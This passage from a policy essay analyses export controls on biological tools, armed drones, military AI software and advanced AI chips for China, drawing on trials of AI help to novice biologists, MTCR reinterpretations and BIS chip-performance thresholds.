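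Individual members have not filled the gap. The United States briefly had a rule on the weights of the most powerful general-purpose models, but never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. *From Turing to Tomorrow* discusses the option of identifying the riskiest biological tools and giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. Britain's foreign ministry has also funded work on using AI to aid export control. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025), part of that work, describes a South Korean system that helps officials classify large volumes of nuclear exports.

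Several researchers propose that the companies running AI models vet their users. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well language models use protein-design tools, supports giving different levels of access to users with verified research credentials. This is similar to how the Australia Group treats equipment buyers, but it works only for models accessed remotely, not those that anyone can download.

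### How much AI helps

The case for controlling AI tools depends partly on how much they would help someone without expert training. *ABLE* found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts on written tests of reasoning and interpretation in protein design. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that general-purpose systems can provide detailed information relevant to weapons development, including laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments.

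Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and the largest trial of whether AI helps novices with it found much less benefit. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

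Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

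The result is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial probably could not have detected a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of novices to finish with AI and 12 percent without it, far more than did in either group. Participants had trouble getting good answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone with more training, or more practice with AI, might have gained more.

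Hong and colleagues also gave every participant a working laboratory and a stock of materials. Export controls are meant to make those things hard to get, so the trial measured how much AI helps someone who has already got past the controls. Most participants still failed, which suggests that practical skill remained a serious obstacle in 2025. It also suggests that governments should not neglect equipment while they decide what to do about models, because someone with better written advice still needs a laboratory.

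The models in the trial are now well out of date. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 was available, and the newest model used was Claude Opus 4.1. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower risk threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

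These are a company's judgements about its own products, and they do not show how many novices would now succeed in a laboratory. But they make the 2025 trial an unreliable estimate of the current danger. The trial is better evidence that high scores on written tests can greatly overstate how much AI helps in practice.

### Medicine and the treaty's promise to poorer countries

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposes two duties that can conflict. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Developing countries have long complained that the Australia Group, an export-control group that chooses its own members, puts preventing proliferation ahead of peaceful exchange. A delayed export licence can hold up vaccine research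 or disease surveillance in places with few other suppliers.

China has taken up this complaint at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on the peaceful use of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and many governments saw them as criticism of the supplier groups. Every country in the Australia Group voted against them or abstained. Kazakhstan, a non-member that voluntarily follows the Group's rules, voted for all three. Brockmann thinks support for the resolutions also came from wider grievances, including anger about sanctions.

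The Group replies, in a statement published by the WTO, that its controls do not hinder legitimate trade and that they help create the trust that makes such trade possible. Its guidelines support this, since they let officials refuse an export only where they see a weapons purpose or a significant risk of diversion. Since 2004, a binding Security Council resolution has also required every state to maintain effective export controls, and most of the countries that have created such systems since then use some version of the Group's lists. Brockmann also points to research suggesting that countries with strong controls become more trusted partners in high-technology trade.

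This is a good answer to the charge that the Group exists to keep poorer countries behind. It is less convincing on delay and secrecy, because outsiders can't tell how many honest laboratories wait months for equipment or never apply. The Group could publish figures on refusals and processing times without naming buyers.

The reply is much less convincing for the American rule of January 2025. BIS acknowledged that the instruments could contribute to advances in health, food and agriculture, yet it applied a presumption of denial to every Chinese buyer, including those with no connection to the military. Such a rule makes it easier for China to argue that biological export controls are meant to hold back competitors. That harms nonproliferation, which depends on Chinese manufacturers turning away the same dangerous buyers that American and European ones do.

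## Armed drones and military AI: restraint in arms transfers

Competition with China led American officials to tighten their controls on biological instruments but loosen those on armed drones. They loosened the drone controls because buyers they refused could turn to manufacturers in China, Turkey or Israel. For years the United States treated its largest drones like missiles that might carry nuclear weapons and sold them to very few countries. It relaxed that policy in 2020 and again in 2025. The rules it relaxed concern how far a drone can fly and how much it can carry, but an armed drone's abilities increasingly depend on its software.

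### Why a drone counted as a missile

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of Category I items, which include complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They may not export the factories that make these at all. Members have more freedom to approve exports of Category II items, which include drones that fly as far with a lighter load.

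The two numbers go back to a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983, according to Richard Speier's case study of the negotiations, which Tom Karako quotes in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre where it expected such missiles to appear. An army there would need a range of about 300 kilometres to hit targets well beyond the border from launchers kept well behind it.

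Large American drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk exceed that threshold. So does the F-16 fighter, but the MTCR excludes crewed aircraft. The United States could therefore sell a Gulf monarchy jets that carried more than a Reaper and flew several times faster, while applying a presumption of denial to the Reaper itself. This inconsistency was probably the best argument for changing the rule, though stricter limits on jets could also have removed it.

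The rule's purpose was nonproliferation, but for drones its main effect was to limit sales of conventional arms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) finds it unclear whether any country was seeking drones to build cruise missiles, and notes that two RAND reports played down the danger. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were both fighting in Yemen, and Washington had turned down their requests for large drones, according to Kimball's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020).

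Both also bought armed drones from China, which is not a member of the MTCR. China promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines, but according to press and expert reports, it has exported Category I drones. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, argued that the rule was giving the market to sellers who cared least about where weapons ended up. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), he called this a loss for nonproliferation as well as for business.

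The MTCR was only partly responsible for the lost sales, however. Turkey is a member, and it built its drone export business largely on the Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms and so falls far below the Category I line. The strong presumption of denial did not apply to drones of that size, although Karako blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Bayraktars instead of American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told reporters in 2020 that the market was moving towards smaller drones anyway, and that easing the Category I restrictions would not win back buyers from China or Israel.

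### The reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement, proposing in 2018 that slower drones be treated as Category II. American officials pressed the idea at five meetings of the MTCR's technical experts and two plenaries. Ford reports that many members supported it, but the regime works by consensus, and he accused unnamed governments of "foot-dragging". On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration went ahead without consensus.

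| Date | What became easier | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Officials treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II | Presumption of denial for cruise missiles and faster drones |
| January 2025 | Officials get more discretion over all Category I systems, including missiles, for partners with strong export controls | The presumption itself, and the bar on exporting complete factories |
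| September 2025 | Officials review drones as they review crewed fighter jets | Case-by-case review under general arms sales policy; missiles stay under the old rule |
| August 2026 | Most civilian drones that fly for less than three hours need no licence for most destinations | Controls on drones with a range of 300 km or more, and on military end users |

Ford defended the 2020 change as a legitimate use of the existing guidelines. He wrote that a government can overcome a presumption of denial, like the presumption of innocence. The comparison is weak because a court needs evidence about the individual defendant, while Washington overcame the presumption of denial for a whole class of aircraft before looking at any particular buyer. Ford was more convincing when he argued that rules based on fixed technical limits become outdated. He also promised that officials would still examine each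 sale, and that buyers could not arm an unarmed drone without American permission.

The September 2025 change dropped the speed test and moved drones from a rule written to stop the spread of nuclear delivery systems to the ordinary process for arms sales. American law still requires officials to consider whether a sale would "contribute to an arms race or regional instability", which reflects the aim of arms restraint, but they no longer start from a presumption of denial.

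Officials gave largely commercial reasons. The 2018 U.S. drone export policy listed trade opportunities for American companies first among its five objectives. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes a State Department note to Congress about "opening new markets for the U.S." and an anonymous official who wanted the country to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". In 2020 the White House also made a military argument, complaining that the old standards weakened deterrence by leaving allies with inferior equipment.

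The August 2026 change was even more openly aimed at helping industry. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) notes that President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones on the same day. The change may have saved little paperwork. When BIS issued a narrower version in January, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), it expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year.

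It is hard to attribute the sales that followed to these changes. In March 2025, six months before the second reinterpretation, the State Department approved Qatar's purchase of MQ-9B drones, a newer relative of the Reaper. The sale was worth an estimated $1.96 billion, according to *Qatar* (2025), a notice from DSCA, the Pentagon's arms sales agency. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reported that the September change would unlock a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s. A year later there was no public sign that Washington had approved the request, although Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) shows that officials were willing to sell the kingdom the F-35, a much more advanced aircraft. The drones' manufacturer, General Atomics, had signed $12 billion of MQ-9B deals by July 2026, according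 to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. But its customers include Britain, which was already buying large American drones before 2020.

Critics worried about precedent. Stohl thought the 2020 decision would let other countries ignore international restraints. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that easing the rules for drones could legitimise easing them for conventionally armed missiles. He has proved partly right, since President Biden's memorandum of January 2025 covered missiles as well as drones, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. Karako now wants a presumption of approval for transfers of missiles, and the factories that make them, to close allies.

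Karako's argument is partly about nonproliferation. He thinks allies that lack good conventional missiles will be more tempted by nuclear weapons, and he points out that former Japanese prime minister Abe Shinzo suggested in 2022 that Japan consider a nuclear-sharing arrangement with the United States. This is a serious point about Japan and South Korea, but it offers little guidance on which other countries should get the weapons. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, writing for the Washington Institute (2025), welcomed that year's policy change but noted that the administration had set out no clear principles on which drones it would sell to whom.

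### When an algorithm counts as a military item

Control lists can easily specify range and payload, but a model that picks out targets has no comparable specification. Kolja Brockmann explains in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI how existing controls can still apply to such a model. Officials can treat algorithms, training data and trained models as either "software" or "technology", and each category has its own test.

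Software is controlled if a control list describes it or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, is controlled only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the performance that put the product on the list. Governments generally exempt published material, basic scientific research and software that anyone can buy in a shop.

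Suppose a company wants its military drone to recognise tanks in infrared video. It starts with a general image-recognition algorithm, which is probably public and has so many uses that it would rarely count as "required". The company then collects thousands of infrared images and labels the tanks in them. The labelled images have a much more obvious purpose, so officials could reasonably treat them as controlled technology if they help a listed system reach its controlled performance. Officials would also have good grounds to treat the finished model, adapted to run on that drone, as specially designed software.

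Brockmann notes that arms producers often build or commission their own data sets, which makes such cases easier to judge. General-purpose products are much harder to judge because a company can put an off-the-shelf model into a weapon even if the model wasn't designed for one. Brockmann accepts that controlling every such product would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. A buyer can also do the specialised work in its own country by downloading a published model and training it on its own pictures of tanks, in which case no controlled item crosses a border.

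End-use controls fill some of this gap. The international standards that Brockmann describes apply them to unlisted software for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Most countries that buy armed drones are not under such an embargo. The American rules on military end users go further and include China, and BIS kept them in place for drones and drone software when it relaxed its other controls in August 2026.

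The August rule also came with guidance on what makes a drone military. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a manufacturer should review a drone for the stricter military category if it has added even one minor feature for a military customer that a civilian version would lack. The guidance refers to a "feature or capability", so a software function could presumably be enough. Yet Lester (2026) explains in *BIS eases US export controls on drones* that the same rule lets companies send much civilian drone software, including updates to operating software, to most destinations without a licence. A company therefore needs to check whether each update has changed the legal status of the drone that receives it.

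Officials would have trouble catching a company that got this wrong. Brockmann writes that policing file transfers has to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics, and that some researchers don't realise they are exporters. Governments have never agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify refusing a sale, whereas treaties and supplier groups provide that standard for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann suggests states begin by naming the uses that should trigger strict controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

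### Counting weapons that change after delivery

American officials make a judgement much like Wassenaar's undefined test of "destabilising accumulations" when they notify Congress of a major arms sale. Two April notices in the Federal Register (2026) for sales to the United Arab Emirates, one worth $2.10 billion, both include the assurance that the sale "will not alter the basic military balance in the region". The identical wording looks more like a standard formula than the result of a calculation.

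A real calculation would probably start by counting hardware, but software makes that count misleading. A country with 100 drones and 20 crews, each able to fly one drone at a time, could fly only 20 at once. A software update that let each crew supervise five drones would allow it to fly all 100. A neighbour counting aircraft would still get 100, because the country would have imported only software.

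Hardware still limits what software can achieve. A software update cannot give a country more missiles or let a short-range drone cross a region. An observer could therefore estimate the worst case by assuming that every drone runs the best software available. But that assumption would make any large fleet look threatening, and neighbours who planned for the worst case would buy more drones themselves.

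In a discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Karako said of arms control in general, with AI among his examples, "I don't think we know what the stuff is". Ford's paper suggests one way around this problem. He wrote that the State Department, in setting norms for cyberspace, tried to define bad behaviour by its effects instead of by the tools involved. A similar rule for drones might restrict autonomous target selection whatever program performs it. But outsiders can usually see what a weapon's software does only during tests or in a war, which is late for an export control.

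I think governments would do better to treat certain software updates as arms transfers. A manufacturer would need a licence before sending an update that added autonomous targeting to drones it had already delivered, and its government would report the update to other Wassenaar members much as it reports aircraft sales. These reports would show when a seller had made a fleet much more capable, but they would not measure an accumulation of arms and would miss buyers who write their own software.

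### Influence after the sale

Supporters of drone exports argue that American sales come with conditions that Chinese sales lack. American law restricts how buyers use American weapons and forbids them to pass the weapons on without permission. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials monitor how countries use exported drones, and that buyers of Category I drones must consult Washington periodically about their use. If a government is going to get armed drones anyway, it seems better for it to get them with these conditions.

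The war in Yemen is a counterexample. Saudi Arabia was flying American fighter jets sold under similar conditions, and Kimball writes that both it and the Emirates carried out air strikes on civilian targets in a war that killed tens of thousands of civilians. Senator Bob Menendez called the 2020 decision "reckless" because he expected it to put more deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. Defenders of the sales could reply that the bombing would have been worse without American pressure, but this can't be tested.

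The case for selling depends on buyers being able to turn to China or Turkey instead, but such buyers can also ignore American objections after the sale or threaten to place their next order elsewhere. A government selling partly to keep its market share will be reluctant to test that threat. Washington is likely to have the most influence over buyers with no other supplier, and for those buyers the fear of losing the sale to China is little reason to approve it.

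Software could strengthen the seller's position. A manufacturer can withhold updates from a customer that breaks its promises, which is far easier than getting an aircraft back. But buyers who expect to disagree with Washington therefore have a reason to choose a supplier that will hand over the code.

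## The October 2022 controls on AI chips for China

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced that sellers would need a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. Chinese companies had few alternatives to American AI chips, because the American company Nvidia designed most of the chips that developers used to train large AI models, whereas governments that couldn't buy American drones could usually get them from China or Turkey. BIS tightened the October 2022 controls in 2023 and 2024.

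### Weapons and the size of the lead

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls mainly by citing weapons. BIS wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development". It also mentioned intelligence gathering and surveillance of Chinese citizens.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader strategy at a technology conference. He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing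 and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) describes the October rules as the policy Sullivan had previewed, and calls it a new approach to "technology containment".

These two reasons would lead to different rules. To slow weapons programmes, BIS could set a threshold at what weapon designers need, investigate buyers, and apply the same test to every country whose weapons worried it. To keep the largest possible lead, BIS would refuse chips to nearly everyone in China, keep the threshold fixed as American chips improved, and withhold the machines China needed to make its own. The October controls are much closer to the second design.

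BIS justified covering civilian buyers by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between the country's civilian and defence industries. The policy makes end-use controls harder to apply because exporters have more difficulty telling where a product will end up. But the argument has no obvious limit, since if any civilian company might help the army, a government can justify refusing almost anything to any of them. The 1976 Pentagon report that favoured controlling computers even in ordinary commercial use had much the same problem.

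BIS officially controlled the chips for "regional stability". That sounds like arms restraint, but arms restraint between rivals would also limit other countries' build-up in the region, which BIS did not propose. The references to weapons of mass destruction were more useful legally. ECRA lets BIS restrict what Americans do abroad, even with wholly foreign goods, when their work supports nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence. It does not let BIS do so to preserve a technological lead. BIS therefore announced that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons, and required a licence even when nobody could establish what the chips were for.

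### What the rule covered

The October rule combined several kinds of control. The simplest was a new entry on the Commerce Control List for powerful chips and the computers that contain them. A separate end-use control covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer above a certain size, including chips less powerful than those in the new entry.

For chip factories, BIS used the type of chip that a factory makes. The limits were:

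- processors made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one (smaller numbers mean newer generations)
- flash memory with at least 128 layers
- working memory, or DRAM, made with an 18-nanometre process or a more advanced one

Anyone who knew that an item under American jurisdiction would help a Chinese factory make such chips needed a licence to supply it, even if the item was not listed. BIS also listed some specialised chipmaking equipment, and suppliers needed a licence to send it to any factory in China.

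Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a control on shipments from the United States would not have covered them. BIS therefore used foreign direct product rules, which treat a foreign-made item as subject to American law if its makers used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant that depends on them. Under these rules, a Chinese company that designed an advanced AI chip with American software would also need an American licence to send the design to a factory abroad. BIS applied a broader version to 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres, universities and AI companies.

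The restrictions on American citizens, permanent residents and companies took effect on 12 October, five days after the announcement. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

BIS would presume denial for most licence applications. It would review applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or close partner countries, which helped firms such as Samsung that had already built plants there. The rule also exempted deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer working on these chips in California needed no new licence. That exemption makes sense for a country trying to stay ahead by attracting foreign scientists, which Sullivan had discussed in the same speech.

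BIS expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year. About 1,600 of those would come from the controls on chips and computers, and five from the supercomputer control.

### Calculating a chip's power

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), a name that it introduced in 2023 for a measure much like the one it had used the year before. The formula starts with the operation that AI training repeats most, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. BIS counts this as two operations:

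TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

Chips can handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts different formats on one scale. If a chip supports several formats, its highest TPP is the one that counts.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the more powerful version of the A100's successor, the H100, but that figure assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. BIS disregards this shortcut, which leaves about 989 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 15,800.

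In 2022, BIS required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 slightly exceeded the first threshold and met the second exactly.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule? | Licence for China under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
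| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The transfer rate matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slow connections leave chips idle while they wait for data, which was also the weakness of the improvised clusters of the 1990s. BIS seems to have hoped that limiting connection speeds would prevent frontier training without restricting other uses.

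Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were essentially the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. It could sell them to China without a licence. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for much of the lost speed.

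Because the first rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, it put no ceiling on computing power. This was a more serious flaw than a threshold set slightly too high. Nvidia could have sold China a chip ten times as powerful as the A100 if its connections were slow enough.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer-rate test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to export to China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, however slow its connections.

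To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Three chips of 200 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,600, would together match the 4,800 limit while each stayed far below it. But each would have a density of 8, and the new rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip with the same TPP but an area of 800 square millimetres would have a density of only 2 and need no licence. Chips between these extremes fell into a second tier, which sellers could export to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection.

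The rules were looser for gaming computer chips. Those with a TPP below 4,800 needed no licence under the new entry, and sellers could use the notification procedure for more powerful ones. A military laboratory could therefore look for a few good processors in a computer shop, but BIS was evidently more worried about buyers who wanted thousands.

The 2023 rule also required licences to export chips to dozens of countries besides China, mainly because Chinese companies were obtaining chips through them. For most of these countries, BIS applied a presumption of approval unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The presumption covered Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Separate controls on nuclear end uses still applied there, but a rule written mainly to slow nuclear weapons programmes would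 be unlikely to make it easier to export chips to Pakistan than to China.

A companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, and put 140 more organisations on its list of restricted entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

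It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. A processor without enough of it spends much of its time waiting for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the limits generally allow a standard about eight years old and restrict newer ones. American chips with memory already attached were subject to the existing chip rules, so this control mainly affected Chinese companies that wanted to buy memory for their own processors.

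The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also shifting its reasons for the controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) still cited nuclear weapons and missiles, but devoted much of its explanation to China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry. BIS described the plan as a threat to the technology leadership of the United States and its allies. It also warned that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Denying memory chips to Chinese manufacturers does little to reduce that danger, which exists wherever non-experts can use a capable model.

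### The Netherlands and Japan

American companies make many, but not all, of the machines in a chip factory. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government had never let it ship one to China. ASML also dominates the market for the previous generation of machines, which can still produce advanced chips, but with more steps and waste. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies make equipment for coating, etching and cleaning wafers.

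The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch controls on the better machines of the previous generation took effect in September. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules. Japan required individual licences for exports to most of the world and gave easier treatment to about 40 friendly destinations, which let it describe the measure as an ordinary contribution to international security.

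This small group was much easier to organise than a nonproliferation regime. BIS had written in 2022 that it would replace its own controls if one of the multilateral regimes adopted equivalent ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement was the natural candidate, but it cannot adopt controls without Russia's consent. Agreement among three countries could achieve most of what was needed to keep ahead of China.

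Even so, the group moved slowly. BIS said it put the 2022 rule into force quickly because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment. The Dutch controls came almost 11 months after the American ones. Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime and kept buying machines that were still legal. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The December 2024 rule extended American jurisdiction over more foreign-made equipment, threatening foreign companies with direct regulation by Washington. It exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other partners, which rewarded governments that regulated the companies themselves.

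### How much computing a weapon needs

The controls are poorly matched to the computing needs of nuclear weapons designers. Simulating an explosion usually calls for 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can accumulate and spoil the result, while training an AI model works well with 16 bits or fewer. On 64-bit arithmetic alone, the A100 would have a TPP of 1,248 and the H100 about 4,300, both too low to require a licence. They need one because of their speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

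The H800 is an even clearer example. Nvidia had slowed the chip's connections and drastically cut its 64-bit performance, which left it poor at physics simulations but excellent for AI. If BIS had been mainly concerned about weapons simulation, it might have welcomed this design. Instead, it banned the H800 in 2023, explaining that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models.

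Programmers can work around missing 64-bit hardware by combining several low-precision operations to get a more precise answer, and AI models can approximate some simulations with much less computation. These methods give weapons laboratories some reason to want AI chips, but they don't explain why the threshold tracks AI training so closely.

BIS did write one control with simulations in mind. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. But the rule's examples suggest that weapon designers can manage with less. BIS cited two Chinese supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that it believed were in use for nuclear explosive work. When first built, they had peak speeds of about 5 and 55 petaflops.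 After the United States cut off the supply of Intel processors for Tianhe-2 in 2015, its operators installed Chinese ones and nearly doubled its speed.

Military AI is more varied. The 2023 rule lists uses such as automatic target recognition, autopilots, guidance for hypersonic weapons, battlefield decision-making and cyberattacks. Some of these need little computing power. An engineer might train a program to recognise tanks in photographs by running eight good chips for three days, or 576 chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 language model in 2024, nearly 5,000 times as much. The finished tank program also has to run on a small processor inside a drone or missile, where a data-centre chip would not fit.

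The case for the controls is stronger for cyberattacks and military planning. Both could benefit from the most capable general-purpose models, and an army would need many chips to run many copies of such a model at once. A threshold based on frontier training makes sense for these uses because the same model may serve both civilian and military purposes.

The drawback is that the threshold applies regardless of who uses the chips. Training a model to write advertising copy or plan deliveries uses the same arithmetic as training one to plan an attack, and sometimes a single model can do all three. Chinese hospitals, banks and carmakers therefore face the same restrictions as a company that works for the army.

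The restrictions may even affect civilian companies more than the armed forces. When chips are scarce, the Chinese government can give its armed forces first claim on those already in the country. A military that needs a few thousand chips will probably find them, while a civilian company that wants 100,000 will not. The controls are therefore unlikely to deprive a particular weapons programme of chips. Their military value depends mostly on slowing the whole Chinese AI industry, which supplies the armed forces with their best models. This military argument is coherent, but it relies on the policy Sullivan described of keeping a broad technological lead.

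### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls widened the gap between the chips that American and Chinese developers could legally buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's best chip had 3.54 times the TPP of the best one it could export to China under the 2022 rule, and 23.6 times under the controls in force in January 2025. BIS had kept its main TPP limit at 4,800 while the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 17 months. In the 1990s, by contrast, officials kept raising the computer thresholds as ordinary machines improved.

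These ratios compare single chips at their theoretical peak performance. A buyer can make up part of the difference by using more chips. The comparison also leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a model runs. The gap shrank back to 3.54 times when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200.

China's share of the world's AI computing is a better measure of what is available to its developers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts that share at about 11 percent, based on Epoch AI's data and measured by the electrical power the chips draw. Its share of actual computing is probably smaller, because many of its chips do less work per watt than the latest American ones. According to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's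 AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch acknowledges that its data do not capture every chip. Smuggled chips are easy to miss, and ownership figures do not show how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad.

The gap between the models is much narrower. In January 2026, Epoch's researchers calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

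The Next Web (2026) reports even closer results from Stanford University's annual survey of AI. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. A 39-point lead is usually interpreted to mean that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This is more meaningful than the article's figure of less than three percentage points, because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero. The American advantage is small, but the ratings measure which answers people like and are less informative about long or difficult technical work.

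Chinese developers have complained about limited access to chips and computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had gaps in general knowledge because the company had used less computing power for training than the leading American companies. The following month Justin Lin, who was leading work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

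These statements are useful because they come from people who would know. But those people also have some interest in blaming a shortage of chips, since it is a flattering explanation for being behind and complaints may encourage Washington to relax the rules. DeepSeek's comment on V3.2 is more credible than a general complaint because it appeared in a technical paper and concerned a specific weakness in the company's own product.

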